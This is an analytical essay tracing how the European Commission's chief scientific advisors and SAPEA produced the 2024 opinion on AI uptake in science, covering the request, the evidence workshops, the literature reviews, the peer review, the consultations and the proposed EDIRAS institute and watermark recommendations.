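# How the European Commission's chief scientific advisors produced their 2024 opinion on AI in science

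## Who asked for the opinion, and what exactly did they ask?

The Group of Chief Scientific Advisors' *Successful and timely uptake of Artificial Intelligence in science in the EU* (2024) advises the European Commission, the EU's executive body, on how scientists in every discipline, from physics to history, might take up AI as a research tool, and on what the Commission should do to help them. Its first proposal is a publicly funded institute, spread over several sites, that would give researchers computing power, curated data and training. The group's seven scientists dated the document 27 March 2024. Two commissioners, Margrethe Vestager and Iliana Ivanova, received it on 15 April, according to European Interest's *A new European institute for AI in science* (2024).

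### The Scientific Advice Mechanism

The seven advisors, who form the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, are part of the Scientific Advice Mechanism (SAM), which gives the Commission independent scientific advice. *Successful and timely uptake of artificial intelligence in science in the EU* (SAPEA, 2024), the report of a foresight workshop that fed into the opinion, describes how the SAM divides its work. The Group makes the policy recommendations. SAPEA (Science Advice for Policy by European Academies), a consortium of academy networks representing around 110 academies, reviews the evidence. A small secretariat inside the Commission links both to the commissioners.

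SAPEA's experts may set out policy options that the Commission could take, but only the advisors say what it should do. SAPEA's *Call for nominations of experts* (2023), which went out to the academies that July, described roughly this division of work. A working group would write an evidence review with conclusions and options, and the advisors would use it to prepare a Scientific Opinion with recommendations.

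The Commission is not obliged to act on the opinion. The opinion carries a notice that it does not represent the Commission's official position, and the advisors offer it as a guide for making policy. The advisors answer independently, but the Commission sets the question. The EU also funds SAPEA, and the secretariat sits in the Commission's research department (DG RTD), which runs much of the research policy that this opinion was about. These ties are not evidence that anyone steered the advisors, but they are a reason to examine the wording of the request closely.

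### Vestager, Ivanova or the whole College?

The documents closest to the request name Vestager as the person who made it. SAPEA's call for nominations, from the same month as the request, describes her as the Executive Vice-President responsible for DG RTD and for digital policy. SAPEA's foresight report also names her, as acting research commissioner. Accounts of the opinion often credit the request to Ivanova, who was research commissioner when the opinion came out.

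Two other documents differ on who made the request. One is SAPEA's evidence review, *Successful and timely uptake of artificial intelligence in science in the EU* (2024), which shares its title with nearly every other document in the project. Its foreword attributes the request to the College of Commissioners, meaning all the commissioners acting together, but its first chapter names Vestager. In the other, the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors acknowledge a joint request from Vestager and Ivanova.

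Mariya Gabriel, the previous research commissioner, resigned on 15 May 2023 with immediate effect after receiving a mandate to form a government in Bulgaria, according to a European Parliament briefing (Del Monte, 2020, updated July 2023). The European Commission's *Statement from President von der Leyen on the resignation of Commissioner Gabriel* (2023) immediately assigned innovation and research to Vestager, and education, culture and youth to Vice-President Margaritis Schinas. SAPEA's reports give Vestager the whole of Gabriel's old title, which slightly overstates her role. Science|Business' *Mixed reception for Vestager as temporary stand in at research* (2023) described Vestager as a caretaker until a replacement arrived.

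Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced Iliana Ivanova as her choice to replace Mariya Gabriel on the evening of 28 June, according to Agence Europe's *Ursula von der Leyen selects Iliana Ivanova to replace Mariya Gabriel*. The nomination was a proposal to the Council and the Parliament. The Commission's formal request is dated 4 July, and Ivanova did not take office until September, so she could not have made the request as commissioner.

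So Vestager made the request. The evidence review's mention of the College is consistent with this, because the SAM formally gives advice at the College's request, and Vestager was the member then in charge of research. The opinion probably names Ivanova because she held the research portfolio by March 2024 and the advice was hers to use. The acknowledgement lists Vestager under her digital title, without mentioning her months as acting research commissioner, and puts Ivanova beside her with the research title. Anyone who read only that page would reasonably but wrongly conclude that Ivanova had made the request as research commissioner.

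### Why the Commission wanted advice in mid-2023

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, and by January 2023 it was the fastest-growing app on record, according to SAPEA's foresight report. Research bodies were already rewriting their rules because of it. ALLEA, the federation of European academies, had a revised draft of its code of conduct for research integrity ready in September 2022, but after ChatGPT appeared, the reviewers insisted that the code cover AI. Science|Business' *Commission gears up to confront the risks generative artificial intelligence poses* (2023) describes this episode and is also the best source for what Vestager's staff were thinking. Liviu Știrbăț, the member of her cabinet responsible for research, told the outlet that "we really cannot afford to sit idly on this". He wanted the Commission to consider, for the first time, how science itself needed help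 with the transition, rather than how science could help other policies.

Some of the worry concerned the Commission's own work. It runs Horizon Europe, a €95.5 billion research programme, and text generators threatened to overwhelm the programme's evaluators with machine-written proposals. Știrbăț described the fear as machines both writing the applications and reading them.

The Commission had also been researching the subject itself. A bibliometric study by its research department (Arranz, Bianchini and colleagues, 2023) found that the use of AI in science was growing fast, with China ahead of the EU and the United States. European Sources Online dates that paper to 9 June 2023, less than a month before the request. In a literature review posted in July, the European Commission (2023) expected AI-assisted discoveries to speed up and listed misuse and threats to research integrity among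 the main challenges.

The EU was also negotiating its AI Act, a general regulation of AI systems, at the time of the request in July 2023. The Group of Chief Scientific Advisors note that lawmakers agreed to exempt systems used solely for research and innovation. This is a good reason for separate advice on science, but it is partly hindsight, because the negotiators had not yet settled the text in July. For the exemption, the advisors cite the deal that Council and Parliament reached five months later, in December. SAPEA later wrote in its evidence review that many of the challenges of AI in research would apparently fall outside the Act.

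The Commission's written reason for requesting the opinion, in a scoping paper quoted by Science|Business, was the lack of a "dedicated and systemic policy facilitating the uptake of AI in science". The EU was already funding AI projects. The Group of Chief Scientific Advisors counts more than 1,000 under Horizon Europe and its predecessor that focused on AI or used it, with over €1.7 billion in EU funding. But the EU had no policy aimed at getting researchers in general to use AI. The advisors' account of their mandate mentions both this gap and a "major" threat of falling behind other global players.

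### The scoping paper

The scoping paper of 4 July 2023 turned these concerns into a question. Sources differ slightly on who wrote it. The opinion's annex on methodology attributes it to "the Commission services", meaning the Commission's permanent staff, while its list of evidence credits the SAM. Both can be right if the secretariat, which belongs to both, wrote it. Science|Business reported that the science advisers had published the paper, which may be true, but the annex attributes the drafting to the Commission's staff. According to the annex, the advisors agreed to do the work as the paper laid it out.

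The main question begins "How can the European Commission accelerate a responsible uptake of AI in science", which includes providing access to high-quality AI and respecting European values. The question then gives three purposes: to increase innovation and prosperity in the EU, to strengthen the EU's position in science, and ultimately to help with the problems that European societies face. *Successful and timely uptake of Artificial Intelligence in science in the EU* (Verraes, 2023), a Commission slide deck from September 2023, numbers these purposes one to three.

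Under the main question the paper set four key areas, each with a question of its own:

- **Vision and foresight.** How much could AI raise scientific productivity, and what would AI-enabled research mean, for good and ill, for European innovation and for society?
- **Scientific process.** What does AI do to the way scientists work, and could it change how science governs itself?
- **People.** How should the EU prepare the education and careers of present and future researchers, and which skills should come first?
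- **Policy design.** What should the Commission do, by regulation, communication or other means, so that researchers across the EU adopt AI responsibly and in good time?

Only the fourth area is directly about what the Commission should do. The other three cover what is needed to answer that question. The first concerns a future for which no evidence yet exists, so the SAM handled it through the foresight workshop and left the second, third and fourth to SAPEA's evidence review.

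The first area is worded differently across the sources. It covers "benefits, challenges and risks" in Verraes's slides, but "benefits, incentives and challenges" in the foresight report and the opinion. The difference may not matter much, since the wording in the slides may be a paraphrase and both reports discuss risks at length.

The Commission wanted the first key area answered by the end of 2023 and, according to SAPEA's call, the complete advice by the first quarter of 2024. That left less than nine months, including the summer, to recruit experts, review the literature, hold workshops, put the evidence through peer review and write recommendations. In its timetable, SAPEA called the product a "rapid" evidence review. Going by the date on the opinion's title page, the advisors finished four days before the deadline.

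### What "accelerate a responsible uptake" left out

The main question is how to accelerate the adoption of AI in science, which assumes that faster is better. A neutral version would have been whether the Commission should speed up adoption at all, or in which fields it should and in which it should wait.

One can defend the Commission for not asking whether scientists should use AI. They were already adopting it, in all fields according to the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, and a policy body has little use for a debate about whether to permit something that is already happening. Clients who commission advice also usually know their general direction and want help with how to proceed. But this defence doesn't cover whether public money should speed up adoption, which depends on whether AI makes science more productive or better. The advisors think a gain in productivity is likely, but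 they write that "conclusive evidence is still lacking". The Commission's request therefore assumed a benefit that the advisors could not confirm.

The Commission restated its direction before it received the advice. On 13 December 2023, it published a policy brief in favour of a tailored European policy to speed up the adoption of AI in science, as ERA Portal Austria's *Commission publishes policy brief on role & potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reported.

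The remit was also limited to AI in research, rather than AI in society. SAPEA explicitly set aside the problems that AI raises in particular social domains, leaving those to the AI Act. The evidence review still includes pages on misinformation, cyberattacks and bioweapons, because SAPEA reasoned that research and its tools can contribute to all of them.

The word "responsible" made the question more than a request to promote AI, and SAPEA's working group gave it considerable weight. The group took it to mean that faster uptake should strive to respect the foundational commitments of science and the EU's own commitments to democracy, the rule of law, fundamental rights and sustainable development. For the commitments of science, the group drew on the sociologist Robert Merton's norms, which include sharing findings openly and subjecting every claim to scrutiny. An opaque commercial model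 whose results nobody can reproduce fits poorly with those norms. This reading of "responsible" also shaped how the group sorted five broad challenges facing policymakers. It tied one to acceleration, which was that public researchers have far fewer resources for AI than companies do. It placed the other four (scientific validity, opacity, bias and rights, and threats to safety and democracy) under "responsibly".

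The scoping paper's framing left the advisors room to discuss harm and propose limits on particular uses of AI. They recommend a permanent European unit to monitor AI in research, including its threats and risks, and support for work on the limits of AI as a source of knowledge. They also want strict guidelines limiting AI tools in peer review and in the assessment of grant applications. But their recommendations do not address whether some disciplines would do better to adopt AI more slowly, and the scoping paper's four questions did not require them to consider this.

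## How was the evidence gathered, and by whom?

On 18 July 2023, two weeks after the date on the scoping paper, SAPEA asked the academies to nominate experts by 14 August. It offered the experts travel costs but no fee. It told the academies that only they could make nominations, though nominees did not have to be academy members. SAPEA staffed both the foresight workshop and the evidence review with these nominees and some others it found later.

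### The working group

SAPEA received 172 nominations for the working group that would write the evidence review. A selection committee of four met on 28 August. Two of its members were the working group's co-chairs, Virginia Dignum of Umeå University in Sweden and Anna Fabijańska of Lodz University of Technology in Poland. Euro-CASE, the network of engineering academies that led the project, had proposed them both, and SAPEA's board approved them after checking their declarations of interest. The other two committee members came from SAPEA's member networks. Patrick Maestro was secretary-general of Euro-CASE, and Marja Makarow was president of Academia Europaea.

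Dignum left about ten days after the committee met. SAPEA's evidence review gives the date she left as 6 September in one place and 7 September in another, and gives no reason. Andrea Emilio Rizzoli, of the Dalle Molle institute for AI research in Switzerland, became co-chair on 19 September. So Dignum helped to choose the group but left before it began its review in October.

The final group had six members from six countries. Besides Fabijańska and Rizzoli, they were Paul Groth (University of Amsterdam), Patrícia Martinková (Czech Academy of Sciences), Arlindo Oliveira (Instituto Superior Técnico, Portugal) and Karen Yeung (Birmingham Law School). Three were women and four were in mid-career. Rizzoli and Yeung worked outside the EU, and none of the six listed a company as an affiliation. Six people could not cover every discipline, so the group relied heavily on workshops and literature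 searches. SAPEA's staff and two professional science writers helped with the writing.

### The foresight workshop

The foresight workshop took place in Brussels on 26 and 27 October 2023. The School of International Futures (SOIF), a foresight organisation, designed and ran it. SAPEA agreed the list of fields with SOIF, the advisors and the secretariat, including health sciences, defence, the arts and "futures thinkers". SAPEA then picked experts from the academies' nominees and from names suggested by SOIF, the secretariat and the European Research Council's executive agency. SAPEA's board approved the selection on 3 October, so the experts had at most about three weeks' notice.

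Twenty-seven experts attended. Most were academics, but others came from the software company Dassault Systèmes and several think tanks. SAPEA's foresight report lists the group as 54% men and 36% women, which leaves 10% unaccounted for. Four observers from the Commission and its agencies also attended, including David Arranz, lead author of the Commission's bibliometric study of AI in science.

Everyone received the scoping paper, a short introduction to foresight and a draft literature review in advance. The exercise then went as follows:

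1. Participants looked at "found" postcards, meaning pictures that nobody had selected for the purpose, and used them to think of neglected topics. They narrowed their ideas to nine topics and clustered these into five themes, with one group working on each.
2. Each group drew a futures wheel, a diagram that starts from one change and works outwards to its second- and third-order effects. The groups then imagined how three such effects might combine, a simple form of what foresight specialists call cross-impact analysis.
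3. Using prompts about the people who might live in that world, each group wrote a short scenario of science in 2035 and presented it as the cover of a popular science magazine.
4. On the second morning the groups compared three "horizons": the present, their scenario, and the transition between them. SOIF asked what Europe would need to do during the transition to ensure that scientists took up AI responsibly.
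5. In a 50-minute open session, participants discussed whatever they liked, including a possible European AI institute. They had ten minutes at the end to name their main takeaways and priorities.

Note-takers sat at every table. SAPEA and SOIF sorted the notes, flipcharts and transcripts by theme, and SAPEA wrote the report from them.

The participants expected AI to be a common tool in all the sciences by 2035. Scientists would use it to test hypotheses, analyse data and find ideas that were not obvious variations on old ones. Datasets might replace papers as the main product of research, and the pressure to "publish or perish" might disappear. They also expected scientists to divide over results that an AI system could not explain. Some would look for the explanation themselves, while others would behave more like engineers and adopt a result if tests showed that it worked. In the most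 extreme scenario, only a fraction of scientists would still work as they do today, and some of the others would do science as a hobby.

Several of the fears were that AI-generated data would mix with human data in the scientific record and later models would train on worse material, perhaps without anyone noticing. Participants therefore wanted certificates for training datasets, and labels or watermarks on AI-made work. They also wanted research grants lasting decades, a budget for "crazy ideas", and spaces where people could avoid AI altogether. In one of the stories, self-sufficient robots published in their own journals, and a human committee tried them for plagiarism.

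Participants thought AI was unlikely to be creative by 2035, and gave new mathematical theorems as an example of what it would not produce. This forecast is already out of date. According to Retraction Watch's October 2026 article *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that month, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, and withdrew three the next day over a sign error.

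The workshop's organisers said they were exploring possible futures, not predicting one, so one wrong forecast does not discredit it. SAPEA also stated that the foresight report was "not a review of evidence". In the opinion's methodology annex, the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors omits this warning and lists foresight as one of four SAPEA workshops that gathered and synthesised scientific evidence. Anyone who read only the annex would give the scenarios more weight than SAPEA did.

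### The three evidence workshops

SAPEA counts three evidence workshops, one for each key area after the first:

| Key area | Date | Format | Invited experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific process | 15–16 November 2023 | Online | 18 |
| People | 7 December 2023 | Online | 9 |
| Policy design | 10 January 2024 | Brussels and online | 9 |

For each workshop, SAPEA and the working-group member in charge chose the experts, mostly from the list of nominees. The experts included Mike Thelwall of the University of Sheffield, who had studied whether machine learning could predict the quality scores of articles in Britain's national research assessment, and Cecilia Rikap of University College London, who writes about the dominance of large technology companies. Commission staff attended all three workshops. SAPEA lists the chief scientific advisors as attending the first and third, but not the second,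 which was on people.

At the workshops, each expert gave a talk and took questions, and every day ended with a general discussion. SAPEA asked the speakers to list the publications they cited, but also to draw on their broad knowledge of the field. The workshops therefore produced a mixture of published findings and expert judgement, which is useful when a technology changes faster than journals can publish research on it, but harder for an outsider to check.

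The opinion quotes the work of at least one workshop speaker. Federica Russo of Utrecht University spoke on the second day of the first workshop, according to the research project SOLARIS (2023). The Group of Chief Scientific Advisors later quoted a paper by Russo and colleagues when they recommended more work on the limits of AI as a source of knowledge.

### Cardiff's literature searches

A team of librarians and review specialists at Cardiff University searched the literature for the working group and carried out rapid reviews, a quicker and narrower form of systematic review. Academia Europaea's *European policy recommendations on AI in Science* credits Cardiff with reviews in all four key areas, although one review covered parts of the first two.

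The Cardiff team started work before the working group existed. On 2 August 2023 it searched three databases for papers whose titles suggested an overview of AI in research, and found 1,471 records, or 887 after removing duplicates. For the key area on people, it searched in November for work from 2022 and 2023 on AI, skills and training, and found 635 records in one database and 210 in another.

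The search on policy design found much less. Cardiff looked for titles that combined AI and science with words such as "responsible" or "uptake". It found 25 papers and kept 11, and for this area it reviewed only abstracts. There was apparently little research on policy design, although it was the area closest to what the Commission wanted to know. The working group tried to fill the gap by asking Cardiff narrower questions, such as how much AI research private companies do and whether the ethics rules for university research on human subjects apply outside universities. Even so, the policy options probably rely more on the experts' own judgement than the rest of the evidence review does.

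SAPEA published the search terms, dates and many of the result counts, so other researchers can repeat much of the work. These records also show some shortcuts. A search for policy documents on research funding returned 44,768 results, and the team downloaded the relevant ones from the first three pages. For skills and jobs, it went through the first 20 of more than 100 pages. No team could have read everything in the time available, but as a result the team saw only the documents that the database ranked highest.

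The working group did not systematically check the literature for sponsorship or conflict-of-interest statements, as SAPEA acknowledges. This is a bigger weakness in AI than in many other fields, because the evidence review reports that the most-cited AI papers come from companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft, and that industry has overtaken universities in building the most significant systems. The group clearly knew about the problem in general, since it asked Cardiff to look into industry collaboration on published papers, but readers cannot tell which of the studies behind a given finding had commercial backing.

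Cardiff also supplied the background on EU law. Frederico Rocha, of the university's European information service, wrote the narrative for SAPEA's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a separate guide to EU policy on AI. SAPEA published it on 15 April 2024, the same day as the evidence review.

### The peer review

SAPEA put the draft through double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers do not know each other's identity. YASAS, SAPEA's network of young academies, proposed the reviewers, and the board approved them. SAPEA excluded Euro-CASE, which was leading the project, from the approval. The four reviewers who accepted were from universities and research institutes in Spain, Sweden, Greece and the United Kingdom.

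Three of the four reviewers endorsed the draft on every point that SAPEA reports. They found that it answered the scoping paper's questions, used up-to-date literature and argued with enough rigour. They also thought the evidence supported the conclusions and policy options, and saw no sign of bias or undue influence. SAPEA does not say which of these points the fourth reviewer disputed. One reviewer complained that the draft did not acknowledge gaps in the evidence on AI in arts and culture, but the working group decided this was outside its scope.

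In response to the other comments, the group distinguished more clearly between AI in research, which was its subject, and research into AI, which it covered only where relevant. It added an explanation of why it concentrated so heavily on generative AI and large language models. It also found more evidence on what happens when public research relies on private tools, and on the humanities, including that they lose fewer researchers to industry. It added a caution to the policy options that many of the problems were too large and complex to solve quickly.

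Most of these improvements are clarifications and additions. SAPEA describes no case in which a reviewer made the group withdraw a conclusion. That could mean the draft was sound, or it could reflect the schedule, since the reviewers' reports, the group's replies and the final draft all had to fit into February 2024.

### The European Research Council's survey

The workshops and searches gave the advisors little idea of what working scientists expected from AI, but a survey helped. The European Research Council's *Foresight* (2023) reports the views of current and former grant holders of the council, the EU's main funder of frontier research. The council's agency worked on the report with the SAM secretariat's unit, with the coming opinion in mind.

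To find respondents, the agency started from a list of 14,829 projects. Keyword searches, staff suggestions and further checks reduced these to 1,046 projects that developed, used or studied AI. Of the 1,034 grantees with these projects, 300 (29%) completed the survey between 16 October and 12 November 2023. Half of the respondents worked in the physical sciences and engineering.

The respondents were optimistic about AI as an assistant. 88% thought it likely or highly likely that AI would speed up the scientific process by 2030, and 81% expected widespread collaboration between people and AI. But 76% thought it unlikely or highly unlikely that AI would carry out research by itself from start to finish. They worried more about the misuse of AI than about their own careers. Intrusive or discriminatory uses were expected by 79%, but 59% thought it unlikely that AI would take over scientific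 jobs and severely damage careers.

These figures come from scientists who were already involved with AI and had won some of Europe's most competitive grants. The figures do not represent scientists in general. The seven in ten who did not reply may also have had different views. The European Research Council acknowledges that its list of projects was incomplete and describes its results as the viewpoint of its grantees.

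The questionnaire asked respondents to choose up to three benefits of generative AI from a list. The survey report says that only 13% believed generative AI could pose research questions and suggest new directions by 2030, but that figure leaves out anyone who believed this and ranked three other benefits higher.

The survey measured what people expected, so it also could not settle whether AI makes science more productive, a question the Commission's request had skipped. One respondent, Marloes Eeftens of the Swiss Tropical and Public Health Institute, had no doubt that AI would increase the number of papers, but thought that was the wrong way to measure progress.

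### Conflicts of interest, academies and the timetable

SAPEA's checks on conflicts of interest were strictest for the people with the most influence. Working-group members had to complete the Commission's standard declaration form, and peer reviewers also filled in a form. SAPEA found no conflicts in either group. Speakers at the evidence workshops only had to declare their interests at the start of their talks. Four mentioned a potential conflict, which the other participants acknowledged, and the talks went ahead.

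This is a reasonable way to treat a speaker, since an expert with a commercial interest may still know something important, and the audience could take the interest into account. SAPEA published a report on each workshop, naming everyone who took part, after letting the experts review it. But the workshops followed the Chatham House rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not who said it. The reports therefore don't show who made which claim, so readers, unlike the audience, cannot discount the claims of a speaker who had declared a conflict. SAPEA accepted this limitation so that experts would speak openly.

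Working through academies gave SAPEA quick access to well-qualified people in more than 40 countries, and its rules on career stage, gender and geography helped guard against a panel of elderly academicians. However, academies' contacts are mostly academics, and none of the experts at the three evidence workshops came from a large AI company. This protected the review from lobbying, but it also meant that nobody there could describe from experience how companies build the models on which many scientists now depend.

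The timetable was probably the most serious limit. SAPEA had planned the first two evidence workshops for October and November and the finished report for the end of February. Both workshops were a month late, but the policy design workshop stayed in January, when the group also had to produce its first draft. Cardiff was still searching for material on research funding and infrastructure on 24 January. The group then expected to give the advisors its final report on 25 March, two days before the date on their opinion. The advisors had attended workshops and knew the preliminary findings, but they must have written most of their recommendations from drafts.

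## How did the advisors turn the evidence into recommendations?

Three of the seven members of the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors prepared the opinion. Nicole Grobert, a professor of nanomaterials at Oxford who chaired the group, co-led the work with Alberto Melloni, a historian of Christianity at the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia. The third was Maarja Kruusmaa, a professor of biorobotics in Tallinn, whose field is the closest of the three to AI. All seven members endorsed the text, according to the group's acknowledgements.

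SAPEA writes in its evidence review that four advisors were involved, but names only these three. This may be a mistake, or SAPEA may have counted an advisor who attended workshops without drafting anything.

Melloni, one of the three leads, is a historian of religion. His background was relevant because the question covered every discipline. The opinion has much more on languages, heritage and history than SAPEA's policy options do, but the documents don't show who wrote those passages. None of the three leads specialised in the economics or regulation of AI, so they went outside the group for that expertise.

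### Four consultations

The secretariat helped the advisors organise four consultations in addition to SAPEA's workshops. One was an "expert elicitation", which collected specialists' judgement directly to add evidence on technology governance, the digital economy and innovation policy. Four people took part: Stefan Larsson of Lund University, Stefan Leijnen of the University of Applied Sciences in Utrecht, Cecilia Rikap of University College London and Steve Roberts of Oxford. Roberts contributed jointly with two other professors, Ben Lambert and David Gavaghan, which suggests a written submission. The advisors give no date for the exercise.

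In February 2024 a sounding board of five experts reviewed a draft of the recommendations. Two of them, Leijnen and Rikap, had already helped to inform the draft. The other three were Olga Demler of ETH Zürich, Dave Lewis of Trinity College Dublin and Alistair Nolan of the OECD, an economic organisation of mostly rich countries whose 2023 book on AI in science the advisors quote.

Rikap's part in the process was unusually large. She had spoken at one of SAPEA's evidence workshops, and SAPEA's working group cites her research for the claim that large technology companies profit from academics' work without sharing the resulting patents. The advisors then recommended helping European firms to compete with "large multinationals harvesting research results, code, and data from European researchers". Other people make the same argument, so Rikap may not have been the source. But a reader who finds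 this concern in the workshops, the evidence review, the elicitation and the sounding board could easily mistake one scholar's influence for wide agreement.

The advisors also discussed the evidence and its relevance to policy with the Commission's policy experts. This is the least documented of the four consultations. The annex names everybody else consulted but no Commission officials, and the advisors give no date. Such a meeting can help advisors avoid recommending things the Commission already funds. But the Commission had requested the advice and could most easily have influenced it at this meeting, so a list of those present would have been useful.

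The last consultation was a stakeholder meeting in March 2024. The chairs of SAPEA's working group presented their preliminary results, and the advisors presented the "areas under consideration" for the opinion. The stakeholders therefore heard about topics, while the sounding board had seen draft recommendations. The advisors list 17 participants:

- **Universities and research organisations:** CESAER, the Coimbra Group and YERUN (three university networks), the French research body CEA, and the Bavarian Research Alliance
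- **Research funders and open-access advocates:** Science Europe and cOAlition S
- **Libraries:** LIBER and IFLA
- **Shared research facilities:** ELIXIR and the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL), both in the life sciences
- **Computing and industry:** Google, the supercomputing company ParTec, the supercomputing platform ETP4HPC, Allied for Startups, the AI and robotics association Adra, and the Association for Computing Machinery

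Google is on the list, although nobody from a large AI company had spoken at the three evidence workshops. By March, there was little time left to act on what Google or the others said. The list includes no trade union, patient group or commercial publisher.

The annexes list who came to the meetings, but not what they said. The annex on methodology refers to reports or notes of the meetings online, but gives no address for them. A few passages in the recommendations may come from the consultations. For example, the advisors write that "evidence gathered" for the opinion showed that many scholars, including top AI experts, barely know how to get access to existing AI tools and facilities. They cite no source for this, and it sounds like something people would say in a meeting.

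The annex's list of evidence sources was also compiled carelessly. It includes the sounding board and the stakeholder meeting but leaves out the elicitation, the only one of the four set up to collect evidence.

### Did the evidence come first?

SAPEA reviews the evidence first, and the advisors then write their opinion "based on the evidence", according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Science*, the Scientific Advice Mechanism's web page for an event in April 2024. This order makes it harder for advisors to decide what they want and then look for support.

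The plan in SAPEA's call for nominations roughly followed that order. The actual timetable slipped most at the point where the evidence review should have passed to the advisors:

| Step | Plan in July 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Workshops on scientific process and people | October and November 2023 | November and December 2023 |
| Advisors' "first statement" | December 2023 | No mention in later accounts |
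| Workshop on policy design | January 2024 | 10 January 2024 |
| Sounding board on draft recommendations | Not listed | February 2024 |
| Peer review of the evidence | February 2024 | February 2024 |
| SAPEA board's endorsement | February 2024 | March 2024 |
| Finished evidence review | End of February 2024 | Due to reach the advisors on 25 March 2024 |
| Opinion | First quarter of 2024 | Dated 27 March 2024 |

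SAPEA did not explain what the "first statement" would contain, and neither its later timeline nor the advisors' account of their methods mentions one. The advisors may have dropped the idea, or the foresight report may have replaced it, since SAPEA gave that report to the Commission at the end of 2023. The December 2023 policy brief was the Commission's, not the advisors'.

The advisors had two days with the finished evidence review, instead of the planned month or so, but they did not wait for it before starting work. A footnote to their passage on materials science contains a temporary download link to the OECD's book, set to expire on 11 March 2024, so someone working on the opinion had opened that file at least two weeks before the review was due.

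The overlap in February is more important than the two days in March, because the sounding board was examining draft recommendations while four peer reviewers were still deciding whether the evidence review was sound and the working group was revising it. If the reviewers had rejected a major finding, the advisors would have had to rework recommendations that outside experts had already discussed. They would have had little time to do this and would probably have been reluctant.

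The advisors could know the evidence before the report was finished. Advisors attended the workshops, and Grobert chaired the SAM's regular coordination meetings, which included the working group's co-chairs. SAPEA had a first draft in January, and most of the evidence had come in by then. SAPEA reported no change after the peer review that could have left a recommendation without support.

I think this reply mostly satisfies the principle that evidence should come first. It does less to address the purpose of the peer review, which could no longer filter the evidence before it shaped the advice. Influence is also harder to trace because the working group and the advisors met regularly during the same weeks that the group was finishing its policy options and the advisors were drafting recommendations. Where their texts agree, either may have persuaded the other.

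### What the advisors recommended

The opinion makes four recommendations, divided into 18 more specific proposals. The first, which the advisors call overarching, is to fund and organise support for the use of AI in research, beginning with EDIRAS, the proposed institute. The second is to improve the quality of data, computing and code, and to give all researchers fair access to them. The third is to link EDIRAS with Europe's existing research facilities and its shared supercomputers, and to support European companies that serve researchers. The fourth is to keep people in charge of AI, mainly through training, better conditions for researchers and careful use of AI in judging their work.

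Many of these proposals develop options from SAPEA's evidence review, but the advisors were selective. They left out a suggestion from SAPEA's working group for publicly funded rankings of scientific journals by rigour and integrity, which were meant to help expose fraudulent journals. The group had also suggested an institute to watch for threats from AI to safety, security, sustainability and democracy. The advisors turned this into a smaller unit for AI in research, which would still monitor proactively, report periodically and make recommendations.

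In at least one case the advisors gave a weaker reason than the evidence review offered. They want strict limits on AI tools in peer review, arguing that such tools help "paper mills" produce fake research, but this concerns how papers are written rather than how they are reviewed. SAPEA's working group had a more relevant reason, which was that nobody had shown that AI could automate peer review. Several scientists at its policy workshop had also argued that humans should keep doing the reviewing.

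### From the BRAIN Institute to EDIRAS

The proposal for EDIRAS appears in three forms across the documents. In the open session at the end of the foresight workshop, participants imagined a Brussels AI Network (BRAIN) Institute that would have a "fail is OK" culture and give researchers across Europe a cloud platform with certified datasets. SAPEA's foresight report describes the institute as inspired by CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

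SAPEA's working group proposed a "European AI super-centre" in the last chapter of its evidence review, and based its case on the gap between industry and public funding. Industry spent an estimated $340 billion on AI in 2021, while the European Commission allocated $1.2 billion. Public researchers therefore cannot build the largest models themselves or properly inspect companies' closed models. The chapter does not mention BRAIN.

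| | BRAIN Institute | AI super-centre | EDIRAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Central hub with satellite centres | Left open | Distributed, with room for new nodes |
| Main purpose | Study AI and build European values into it | Cutting-edge, responsible AI research, with facilities open to other scientists | Help researchers in any field to use AI |
| Funding | Core and project funding, plus industry partnerships | Continuing public investment | Public, alongside a new council to fund AI in science |

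The advisors clearly took the list of what EDIRAS would provide from the evidence review. Both lists include massive computing power, a sustainable cloud infrastructure, a repository of "high-quality, clean, responsibly collected and curated datasets", and a unit for advice and skills. The advisors added only access to interdisciplinary talent. They also cite the foresight report and describe EDIRAS as the "CERN for AI" that came out of the workshop.

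Workshop participants may have brought the idea with them, since the advisors list "CERN for AI" elsewhere in the opinion among existing proposals from outside groups. The distributed structure could come from BRAIN's satellite centres, but the advisors don't say so. They cite a paper on conflict in big science projects to show that such projects can have one site or many, which doesn't favour either structure.

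The advisors changed the centre's purpose more than its equipment. The working group's centre was mainly for AI research, whereas EDIRAS would focus on researchers who use AI, especially in disciplines where few do. This fits the Commission's question better, but it may weaken the original argument, because helping historians and biologists use AI would do little by itself to help public researchers compete with company laboratories at building it.

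The advisors also presented the proposal more confidently than the working group had. The working group called the centre "one possible way forward" for the Commission to consider. It warned that ambitious European science initiatives had had mixed success, and advised the Commission to study why some worked. It also acknowledged that it had not reviewed evaluation studies to judge how effective its options were likely to be. The advisors kept the phrase "possible way forward" but put "Evidence suggests" in front of it, and left out the warning about past initiatives. The evidence showed that public researchers lacked computing power and data, but not that a new institute would be the best remedy.

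### The watermark

The watermark proposal has much less background. The foresight report lists "enforcing a watermark system to label AI-made work" among its "governance insights". The advisors use the same eight words in their opinion, including the unusual phrase "AI-made work". Under data quality, they ask the Commission to "consider" enforcing such a system so that people can tell raw data from AI-generated data.

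The advisors cite no source for the proposal, though they cite the foresight report for EDIRAS. The wording makes it very likely that someone copied the line from the report or from notes behind it, but it doesn't show who. The foresight report's attendance list names no advisors, although the opinion's annex implies that some attended all four SAPEA workshops. The list names four members of the secretariat's unit, the same four who coordinated the project for the Commission. Staff may have added the idea to the draft, or an advisor may have read the report.

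SAPEA's policy options do not include a watermark. The evidence review cites technical work on watermarking text and on whether AI-written text can be reliably detected, so the working group knew about the subject. It also concluded that methods for detecting fake images and audio did not yet offer protection at scale. None of this rules out a watermark, but it is a reason to ask whether one would work before requiring it.

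The proposal is stronger under the next heading, on access to data, where the advisors tell the Commission to "implement mandatory EU digital watermarks" that would distinguish data produced with AI from research and data from citizens' daily activities. They don't explain why "consider" has become "mandatory", or how a watermark would survive in a table of numbers that researchers copy, clean and combine with other data. Different drafters working quickly may have written the two versions.

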